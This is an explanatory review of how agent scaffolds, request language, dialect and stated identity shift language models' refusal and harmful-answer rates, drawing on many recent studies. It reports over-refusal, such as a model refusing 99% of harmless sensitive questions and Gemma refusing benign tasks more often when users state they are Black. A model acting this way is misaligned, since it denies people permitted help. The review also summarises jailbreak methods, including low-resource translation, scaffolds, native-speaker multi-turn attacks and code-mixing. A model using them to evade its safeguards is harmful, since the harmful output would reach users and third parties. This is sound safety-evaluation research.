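# Which Deployment Attributes Most Change the Safety Behavior of Language Models

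## What does it mean to say that a deployment attribute shifts safety behavior?

Companies train large language models, which are programs that reply to text with text, to decline some requests, such as one for help making a poison. Testers check this training by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting the replies that give real help, and they often publish the result as one number. But people use models in many situations. They write in different languages, tell the model different things about themselves, and talk to it for one exchange or for fifty. Many now use it through other software, which gives it documents and lets it run tools. A deployment attribute is a feature of the situation that a tester can vary. Researchers have measured how much several of these attributes change what models refuse and what harmful text they produce.

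The change can be very large. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, the oldest of its four models, on 50 chemistry requests that asked how to make a compound more harmful. The model received the requests directly and through five research agents. Each agent is a scaffold, which is software that wraps a model without altering it, in this case to plan scientific work and call tools. When the requests came directly, GPT-5.2 refused 98.7% of the time and gave a harmful answer 1.3% of the time. Inside the DrugAgent scaffold, it refused 18.7% of the time and gave a harmful answer 50.0% of the time. Inside the STELLA scaffold, it gave a harmful answer 0.7% of the time.

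The harmful share averages about 14% across the bare model and the five scaffolds. That figure is roughly right for two of the scaffolds, at least ten times too high for the bare model and two other scaffolds, and 36 percentage points too low for DrugAgent. Readers could not tell from the average alone which deployment is of most concern.

### What testers count

A harmful request can end in a refusal, in a harmful answer, in a safe answer that helps only with the harmless part, or in a failed answer that is off the subject, garbled or in the wrong language. If every reply gets exactly one of these labels, the shares add up:

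R + H + S + F = 100%

R is the refusal rate, H is the harmful-response rate, S is the share of safe answers, and F is the share of failed answers. Many studies use fewer labels. For example, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. It must be measured separately, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect H. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two training methods that left models with similar harmful-response rates. On a set of harmless questions about touchy subjects such as medicine and computer security, the model from one method stayed close to its untreated base model, while the model from the other refused 99%. Ordinary knowledge tests would have missed this, because their questions are so plainly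 innocent that even a model that refuses far too often answers them. A low over-refusal rate also doesn't guarantee good answers, so *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of "useful compliance", which counts a reply only if it both answers and helps.

Failed answers cause the most confusion, because a garbled reply can count as neither a refusal nor a harmful response. It then makes a model look less safe if only refusals are measured, but safer if only harmful responses are. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's answers) to count a garbled or irrelevant reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly declines. *The Language Barrier* (2024) measured harmful and irrelevant replies separately, and reports more of both in low-resource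 languages, which have little text available for training.

A harm score alone can mislead because it can fall when a model fails to understand requests, even if the model refuses no more often. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), models received a harmful request with a web address and could fetch the page before answering. In four small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the harmful share of answers after a fetch fell from 64.3% for English requests to 52.7% for requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed near 25%, while failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The exact split between refusals and failures is uncertain because it comes from an automated audit without human checks. In a separate check, however, the models could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests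 but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages, so much of the drop in harmful answers seems to be due to incomprehension.

### Why fewer refusals need not mean more harm

When refusals fall by 30 points, those 30 points can go to harmful, safe or failed answers in any mixture. For example, DrugAgent cut refusals of direct requests from 46.0% to 8.7% in GPT-6-Luna, the newest model that Lee and colleagues tested, while the harmful-response rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. If no reply counted as both a refusal and a harmful answer, about 39 points must have moved into safe or failed answers. Lee and colleagues cannot tell how many went to each, because they detected refusals by keyword and harm with LLM judges and did not sort the remaining answers. Many were probably failures, since DrugAgent lowered scores on a graduate-level science test for all three models where they could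 make the comparison. They also warn that technical errors are a poor safeguard, because better models will make fewer of them.

Developers can also reduce refusals deliberately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. The reward for an answer is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward and a curt refusal gets little. The paper criticizes the older training for teaching models to react to apparent intent. For example, o3, which was trained the older way, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused to give the same information when the wording hinted at a bad purpose.

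OpenAI built two models that differed only in whether they received the new training or refusal training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and its automated graders scored the new model as slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Still, a tester who counted only refusals would have missed most of what the new training changed.

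Refusals are still informative. In many of the cases that Lee and colleagues report, refusals fell and harm rose together. For example, when an automated attacker targeted GPT-5.5, the bare model had a refusal rate of 80% and a harmful-response rate of 2%. Inside a scaffold named ChemToolAgent, the refusal rate was 6% and the harmful-response rate was 60%. A drop in refusals is therefore a good reason to read the replies, which is the only way to tell whether harm went up.

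### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a tester sends the same harmful requests in English and in isiZulu, each with and without an agent scaffold, and finds these harmful-response rates. The numbers are invented.

| | No scaffold | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 12% |
| isiZulu | 10% | 38% |

The attributes are language and scaffold, and the values an attribute can take are its levels, so English and isiZulu are levels of language. Moving from English to isiZulu adds 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points without the scaffold and 38 − 12 = 26 points with it. The main effect of language is the average of these two differences, (6 + 26) / 2 = 16 points. Likewise, the main effect of the scaffold is (8 + 28) / 2 = 18 points.

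The interaction is how much the effect of one attribute depends on the level of the other. Here it is 26 − 6 = 20 points, and calculating it from the scaffold's effects gives the same answer, 28 − 8 = 20. Some statistics textbooks halve this figure. A tester who changed one attribute at a time, starting from English without a scaffold, would expect 4 + 6 + 8 = 18% for isiZulu with the scaffold, but the real figure is 38%.

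The main effect and the interaction both depend on conventions. The main effect gives the two scaffold levels equal weight, but real traffic may not. If only 5% of requests came through the agent, switching language would add 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 26 = 7 points on average. The size of the interaction depends on the unit. In ratios, isiZulu multiplies the starting rate by 2.5 and the scaffold multiplies it by 3, which together predict a rate of 30%, so multiplying the two effects accounts for 12 of the 20 points of interaction. The advantage of percentage points is that they convert directly into numbers of harmful answers.

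Interactions in real data can be larger than in the invented example. Lee and colleagues usually count a request as a failure if any of three tries yields a harmful answer. By that measure, DrugAgent raised the failure rate on direct requests by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0 for GPT-6-Luna. The average increase, 33.5 points, doesn't describe any of the four models well.

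Opposite effects can also cancel when results are combined across models. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the four lower-resource languages lowered the share of harmful answers by 11.6 points in the small open models and raised it by 14.2 points in four closed models, all released in 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The change across all ten models in the study was 2.4 points, which on its own would suggest that language hardly matters.

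### Ordinary users and adversaries

Deployment attributes such as language, dialect and profession can vary in ordinary or adversarial ways. Ordinary variation follows users' habits. A speaker of isiZulu writes in isiZulu because it is her language, and a nurse mentions her job because it bears on her question. The concern is that some users get weaker protection, or more needless refusals, than others. Variation is adversarial when someone is searching for failures and picks a wording, persona or language because it makes the model fail. The same attribute can vary in both ways, since anyone with a translation tool can exploit a gap between languages.

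Tests of ordinary use and adversarial tests estimate different quantities. Let p be the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request in a particular situation. A test of ordinary use estimates the average of p over the situations that users bring. An adversarial test often estimates the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which for k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. If p is 1%, at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds 98% of the time. Rates of 1% and 98% can therefore both be correct for the same model and request, but their average does not estimate either quantity.

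The paper also reports a test of plain persistence on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. Each of 160 unaltered requests was sent 50 times at a very high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. The paper notes that many of the requests asked for nothing really harmful, so the figure is weak evidence of danger, but it does show how much of a success rate can come from the number of tries. The paper argues that success rates support a comparison when they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly, and that the quantity depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the tester draws on, what the attacker may do, and how the tester combines attempts.

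Pooling would distort the results of Lee and colleagues in the same way. None of the five scaffolds raised the harmful-response rate for direct requests to GPT-6-Luna, the newest model. But under an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewriting the request based on the model's replies, all five raised the rate by 6 to 28 points from a base of 2%.

Developers and benchmark builders already measure safety in ordinary use separately from safety under attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for challenging prompts, representative prompts and jailbreaks (attacks meant to get round a model's safety training). Even conversations from ordinary users can be unrepresentative if they are selected for difficulty. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on its challenging set do not reflect average traffic, because it built the set around cases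 that existing models handled poorly. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses the same evaluators to score each system with and without attack. It reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap", which shows the effect of the attack that an average of the two scores would hide. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack.

### Input models

Testing combinations of attributes requires a list of what can vary. Software testers have long drawn up such lists, because a program may fail only with a certain browser on a certain operating system. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines an input parameter model as a set of parameters, a finite set of values for each, and a set of constraints that rule out some combinations. The paper's example has three operating systems, three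 browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 combinations. One constraint on the network excludes two, leaving 34 valid test cases.

When the system under test is a language model, the test parameters are deployment attributes and their values are levels. Three languages, two claimed professions, two conversation lengths and the choice of whether to use a scaffold give 24 combinations. If the scaffold accepts only English, a constraint removes the eight combinations that pair it with another language, leaving 16. A tester then picks which of these to run, often so that every allowed pair of levels occurs at least once. Conversation length is a continuous scale that the tester has to divide into levels, and testing only one turn and thirty turns leaves the lengths in between untested.

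An attribute that the tester leaves out is still present in deployment, but in the tests it usually stays at one level, whichever is most convenient, such as English, a single turn or no scaffold. In the invented table, a tester who had not thought of scaffolds would see only the 4% and the 10%. She would report a language effect of 6 points and miss the 38% cell. Running more tests would not help, because none of them would include a scaffold.

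*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in an image classifier, a far simpler system than a language model. The researchers trained it on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, and accuracy fell from 99% to 17% at 90 degrees. They described every image by four factors and calculated what share of the pairs of factor values in the upright images was missing from the rotated ones. This share rose from 0 to 28% as accuracy fell, so it worked as a warning. But only one factor, based on where a second neural network placed the image among the others, changed much with rotation. When they left it out, the share no longer correlated with error. The other three factors were the digit itself, whether it contained a closed loop and how dark the image was, and rotation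 hardly changes these.

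## Does the language of a request still change what models refuse?

The first strong evidence that language matters came in 2023, from attacks that only translated the request. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), reports that the attack succeeded 79% of the time, against less than 15% for high-resource languages. Also in 2023, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests with translations into nine other languages, from Chinese to Javanese. They found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

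Three years later, the language of a request still changes how often most models refuse. Its effect on harmful answers is much less consistent, and some recent models give more harmful answers in English than in any other language.

### Translation alone now does less

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether the 2023 attack still works. They sent requests in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The four African languages are low-resource by a common definition, since each makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They translated the prompts from English with Google Translate. To screen out bad translations, they translated each prompt back into English, scored its similarity to the original in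 three ways, and kept only those at least one standard deviation above the average on all three scores. That left 47 single-turn requests from MultiJail and 55 multi-turn conversations from a set of 537 that had already worked as attacks in English.

On the single-turn requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. Language clearly affected the mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated replies. But when Marx and Dunaiski compared harmful replies with all others, the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence that language has no effect, because 17.4% of 47 requests is only about eight harmful replies, and English had the lowest rate in every model, as we would expect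 if language had a small effect.

Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates with the 83% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. However, Deng and colleagues tested both accidental and deliberate misuse, and Marx and Dunaiski don't say which of the two the 83% refers to. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from an easier test.

The multi-turn conversations gave far higher rates, in English as well. (Why longer conversations raise harm is a separate question, which a later section takes up.) Marx and Dunaiski first sent each translated conversation as a fixed script. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and carry on the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. These are the average harmful-response rates:

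| Language | Fixed script | Native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Kiswahili | 62% | 63% |
| isiZulu | 49% | 62% |
| isiXhosa | 46% | 58% |

With fixed scripts, isiZulu and isiXhosa had the lowest harm rates and more gibberish and unrelated output. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation protected the models in these languages, and that translation quality determines whether an attack works. They cite the gains native speakers made and correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation scores and attack success.

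The table doesn't establish this. With human attackers, success rates were 15 points higher in English, which needed no translation, and 12 or 13 points higher in isiZulu and isiXhosa. A person who can react to the model may simply be a better attacker than a script. Individual skill clearly mattered, since the success rates of the three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%. The two columns also cover different models. The fixed-script figures match averages over all seven, but the native speakers talked to only three, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven.

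Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, examined translation quality prompt by prompt and found that it mattered little. They ran the whole of MultiJail ten times on 61 configurations of closed models, which were 16 models at different randomness settings, and collected 1.9 million replies. They then fitted a model from educational testing, where it serves to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

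P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the general robustness of a language model, and δ adjusts it for one language. The terms weighed against robustness are β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English; γ, the added difficulty of the language as a whole; and τ, any further difficulty this prompt has in this language. α sets how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result to a probability.

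Translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ, though it explained some of the oddest cases. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the translations they rated. In one of the worst, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming it.

The two findings are compatible. Marx and Dunaiski compare whole languages, some of which Google Translate handles badly. Zhang and colleagues compare prompts within each language, using a set that its makers describe as natively translated. Bad machine translation could lower the harm rate of an entire language without affecting τ.

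Marx and Dunaiski published in May 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and all now have successors. Their results are good evidence that translating a request alone had much less effect on refusals by then than it once did, but they can't establish how current models behave.

### Why other studies still find a gap

Several other papers from 2026 report large differences between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured refusal in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, with 572 harmful test requests in each. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in high-resource languages such as German and Japanese, 78.9% in medium-resource ones such as Arabic and Hindi, and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Amharic and Khmer. Between the high- and low-resource languages,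 Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell the most, from 85.6% to 28.8%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell the least, from 94.5% to 70.3%. In the low-resource languages, the models still refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, of which they refused only 9.8%.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found a similar pattern across 18 languages, with refusals dropping sharply between two tiers. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in 75% of the conditions tested for a tier containing Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese, and in 31% for the next tier, which included Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. When harmful requests were simply translated into Zulu, Scottish Gaelic or Yoruba, 97% to 100% of them got past the same model's refusals.

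Much of the disagreement with Marx and Dunaiski comes from what each study counts. The figures above measure refusal, while Marx and Dunaiski count harmful content. Ifebi and colleagues count any coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and their coherence test checks a reply's language and length but not whether it answers the request. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both refusal and harmful content in sixteen models, including some of the newest in this literature. The average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Off-topic replies accounted for most of the difference, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%. These shares are approximate because the LLM judge that labeled the replies agreed with native speakers only about 65% of the time.

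Open weights are another possible explanation. Both studies of refusal by tier used downloadable models with seven to nine billion parameters, while Marx and Dunaiski tested commercial services. But Akinode and colleagues found similar changes in open and closed models. Refusals fell by an average of about 15 points in their ten closed models and about 14 in their six open ones, and harmful answers rose by less than 2 points in each group.

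Differences between one company's models were much larger. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 80.7% of harmful requests in English and 79.9% in the African languages. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83.2% and 63.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest and oldest of the three, refused 81.0% and 43.4%. Testing only in English would have missed these differences. Haiku's harmful answers also rose from 13.9% to 32.6%, so some of the lost refusals became harmful answers. The contrast between the models suggests that the small open models fail so badly because they are small and old, although nobody has varied size and age separately.

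The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement too. Akinode and colleagues, using direct translations of an English benchmark, found that GPT-4o gave harmful responses 9% of the time in Kiswahili and 11% in isiXhosa, close to what Marx and Dunaiski report for the same model. But the rates were 20% to 22% in Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic, which Marx and Dunaiski did not test. Likewise, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. In Marx and Dunaiski's single-turn test, the rate for GPT-4o Mini stayed under 10% in all five languages. The English figures also differ, so these two studies must also have used requests of different difficulty.

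Much of this variation occurs among languages labeled "low-resource". Afrikaans and Kiswahili have the same share of Common Crawl, yet in the multi-turn tests Afrikaans came close to English in most models and Kiswahili did not. Models gave many more off-target replies to Amharic prompts than to Hausa prompts, although the two languages have similar resources. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is Amharic's Ge'ez script, which current models split into many more tokens than Latin script.

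Finally, the choice of requests changes the size of the gap between English and other languages, and sometimes its direction. Akinode and colleagues used three sets of requests: one that translators rendered faithfully from an English benchmark, one that native speakers first adapted to African settings, and one that people in Nigeria wrote from scratch. The table gives harmful-response rates in English, then the average over seven African languages.

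| Model | Translated | Adapted | Written in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% → 3% | 7% → 11% | 9% → 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 4% | 11% → 8% | 20% → 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% → 32% | 17% → 38% | 23% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 22% → 20% |

On the translated set, DeepSeek-3.2 looks perfectly safe in English and unsafe in African languages, but on the set from Nigeria it is about equally unsafe in both. Its rate in African languages is nearly the same on the two sets, so nearly all of the change is in English. One likely reason is that developers have trained their models on requests similar to those in well-known English benchmarks, which would make English look safer than it is. The results from the Nigerian set need some caution, because Akinode and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to discard requests that it refused too easily, which probably raised the English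 rates. However, they don't report filtering the adapted set this way, and on that set the gap is also smaller for DeepSeek and Haiku and reversed for Opus.

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Sixteen of the 22 were Grok models at various settings and four were DeepSeek models, so they are not independent cases. Grok gave harmful answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. An automated audit classed only 2.2% of Grok's replies as failures to understand, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. GPT models were usually least safe in Swahili or Javanese, so the effect of language depends on the developer. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for why some models are less safe in English, though they mention that companies may have set different targets for helpfulness and safety.

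### When a model registers harm but answers anyway

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but still not refused. The replies look the same, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model to tell which happened, and they can do that only if they can download it.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* did this for its three small models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, subtracted the average for harmless prompts, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction v that points from harmless to harmful. Any new prompt with activations h then has a harmfulness score:

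s = h · v

The direction affects whether the models refuse harmful requests. When the researchers removed it from the middle layers, refusal in high-resource languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two.

They then scored prompts in the other languages. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This held even in some languages where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. So the models had information that could help separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but still answered many of the harmful ones. This seems to happen because all the scores are lower in low-resource languages. Harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but fewer score high enough for the model to refuse. Adding more of the direction v restored many refusals,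 and the low-resource languages needed a larger addition than the others.

If this account is right, some of the gap should be easy to repair. The researchers trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, and used it to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. In the low-resource languages, this increased the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5, without retraining the model.

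This account does not explain every failure. The models still did not refuse some requests, however much of the direction the researchers added. Ifebi and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable in languages such as Turkish and Hindi even though refusal fails. For Yoruba and Zulu, however, the separation was close to chance in the models' late layers, and for Guaraní it was nearly absent in every layer. In the least-resourced languages, the models may therefore lack the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, in which case recalibration would help little.

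Earlier work found that a refusal direction taken from any safety-trained language also works in the others, but only one of its 14 languages was truly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that directions from languages where safety training has been effective transfer widely, but that directions from the worst-protected languages don't reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. None of these measurements covers a closed model, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism explains Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior in Yoruba.

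### The safety institutes' joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations of these prompts, though some languages received only part of the set.

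The institutes measured an acceptability rate, the share of replies that are both safe and relevant. Irrelevant replies lower the rate, and some of the prompts were harmless, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a harmful-response rate. An LLM judge labeled the replies first, but the published figures use human annotators' final labels.

The differences between languages were modest, with every language within about 10 to 15 percent of English. English was generally ahead, and the languages behind it included Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili. One model averaged 85.1% and the other 73.7% (the report doesn't specify which is which), and they differed by as much as 31 points on some categories in Kiswahili. Canada's annotators saw no consistent disadvantage for Cantonese in the categories they tested, since replies acceptable only in English were about as common as replies acceptable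 only in Cantonese.

The kind of harm mattered as much as the language. The models protected least well against jailbreaking, particularly outside English, and at least one of the two gave acceptable responses about 50% of the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In most languages, they protected intellectual property best. On privacy, English scored below the best other language by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other. In several languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A simple count of refusals could easily misclassify these replies.

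The institutes call these results indicative. They published one run per language, and most languages had few annotators. The jailbreaking prompts also combined the system's instructions and the user's message in one text, which made it less clear which the model should follow.

### Translated, mixed-language and natively written prompts

Translation changes the language of a request but keeps its content, so it is the only one of these designs that can isolate the effect of language. However, a translated prompt also keeps the original's assumptions, which may not hold where the new language is spoken. In the joint exercise, the Canadian annotators received a prompt meant to test copyright protection for "The Waste Land", but T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Translation also leaves traces in the wording, which can raise or lower the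 share of prompts that get past refusals. When Ifebi and colleagues used prompts with heavier traces of machine translation, that share rose from 14% to 51% for Korean in Aya Expanse 8B, a small multilingual model, and from 15% to 48% for Hindi in Llama.

Prompts that mix two languages are closer to how many multilingual people write, so they can test whether safeguards work in ordinary bilingual use. They are a poor measure of safety in any single language, because the English words help the model understand the request. Lemofouet and colleagues recount an early study in which mixing got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. In the small models that Ifebi and colleagues tested, mixing stayed effective from the best-resourced languages to the worst, with a success rate of 82% for Yoruba in Llama. Akinode and colleagues found a milder effect with newer models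 and mixed prompts that human annotators had checked for naturalness. Off-target replies were less common than with prompts wholly in an African language, and the average share of harmful answers fell slightly, by 1 to 8 points depending on the model, so understanding the request better did not generally make these models more likely to answer harmfully.

Only prompts based on local life can reveal harms with no English counterpart, such as fraud around a particular national exam. But a request written from scratch in Hausa has no English version to compare it with, so a high failure rate could come from the language, the topic or the writer's skill. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of *LinguaSafe*, a benchmark in 12 languages in which some prompts are native but have no matching versions in the other languages. *TukaBench* compromises in its Nigerian set by starting with English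 requests about African situations, which translators then adapted for each language. This keeps an English version for comparison and tests local content, but it doesn't test how people would phrase such requests in their own language.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats language and culture as separate weaknesses and recommends testing each alone and then both together. It advises developers to have native speakers carry out the attacks and to publish results by language and type of harm instead of one total. Commercial services usually combine a model with separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Either part could fail outside English, and the brief raises the question of which one does, which most of the studies above leave open. The small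 open-weight models ran without such classifiers, so their weakness must lie in the models themselves. For commercial services, the brief recommends testing the model and the finished product separately so that developers know which to repair.

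## Do dialect and stated demographic identity change refusal?

People who write to a model in the same language still differ in dialect and in what they say about themselves. One user might signal his identity explicitly by stating that he is a Black man before he asks a question. Another might signal it implicitly by writing in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, from which a model could infer race even if the user never mentions it.

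Testers need to vary dialect and stated identity separately because they reach a model in different ways. Few people state their race in a chat, but products such as ChatGPT can store facts about users and add them to later conversations, so a single mention could affect many later answers. Dialect can be present in every message. The remedies also differ, because a developer can keep race out of stored profiles but can't remove dialect from a user's messages.

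The choice of signal can also change a study's conclusion. *It's How You Ask* (2026) combined two kinds of gender-associated wording with male and female names at the end of the prompt. The wording changed the models' outputs, but the names had almost no effect. A tester who used only names might wrongly conclude that gender signals don't affect a model's outputs. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions.

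The user's identity is also different from the identity of the group that a request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that refuse to write stereotypes about Mexicans but write them about the French. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English prompts that named demographic groups, and none of the Swahili versions. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts containing "Black person". This complicates tests of stated identity, because a user who states his race puts similar words into the prompt, and the words alone might cause a refusal. (Personas that a tester assigns to the model are another matter, which the next sections take up, along with the 15 demographic personas in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025).)

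### Testing both signals on the same prompts

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether stated identity and dialect change refusal in two small open-weight models from 2025, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. The prompts were 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They came from BOLD, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. The models had to respond in one sentence. The task was harmless, so any refusal was an over-refusal.

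Each unfinished sentence appeared with six different instructions. The control was a plain request in standard English. Three versions added a short bio in which the user said he was a sales executive and a White, Black or Singaporean man. The other two had no bio but gave the instruction in AAVE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma, with 2,201 replies per version.

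| Version | Refusal rate | Requests for clarification | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bio | 28.9% | 630 | 7 |
| White bio | 20.7% | 440 | 15 |
| Singaporean bio | 18.8% | 408 | 6 |
| AAVE, no bio | 5.4% | 116 | 3 |
| Standard English, no bio (control) | 4.5% | 95 | 5 |
| Singlish, no bio | 0.8% | 16 | 2 |

Every bio raised the refusal rate compared with the control. The Singaporean bio added 14 percentage points, the White bio 16 and the Black bio 24. Stating that the user was Black rather than White therefore added 8 points, a third of the Black bio's total increase. Every bio stated a race or nationality, so it is unclear how much of the other 16 points came from the rest of the bio, such as the job.

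Dialect had a much smaller effect. Singlish lowered the refusal rate by almost 4 points, while AAVE raised it by about 1 point (19 replies), which is close to no effect. So stated identity and dialect clearly changed the refusal rate in opposite directions only for Singlish.

Haq and Saldías draw a stronger conclusion, that AAVE and Singlish act as a "dialect jailbreak" and get past safety filters that a stated identity triggers. But this compares each dialect with the matching bio, and most of the difference comes from removing the bio. Their statistical model obscures this because it treats the control, which has no bio, as the "implicit" version of a White identity. Their main estimate is that switching from an explicit to an implicit signal cuts the odds of refusal to under 2% of their former level, but it compares a White bio with no bio, both in standard English, so it doesn't measure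 the effect of dialect. The same model puts refusals in AAVE 0.6 points above the control.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence against a general dialect jailbreak. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused often enough to matter. After extra training meant to make it fairer, it refused 5.46% of AAVE prompts and 2.85% of standard American English prompts.

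### The 706 mixed prompts, and what counted as a refusal

For 706 of the unfinished sentences, about a third of the set, Gemma refused some versions and completed others. Haq and Saldías argue that identity is the most likely cause, since the sentence itself stayed the same. However, the count doesn't measure racial bias, because it includes any sentence that Gemma completed in the control and refused with all three bios, and chance differences between replies could have added some. The comparison between bios is more informative. Within the 706, Gemma refused more often with the Black bio than with the White one, a difference far larger than chance would produce (Z = 11.3). This is not separate evidence from the table, because sentences that Gemma always refused or always completed can't contribute to a difference between groups.

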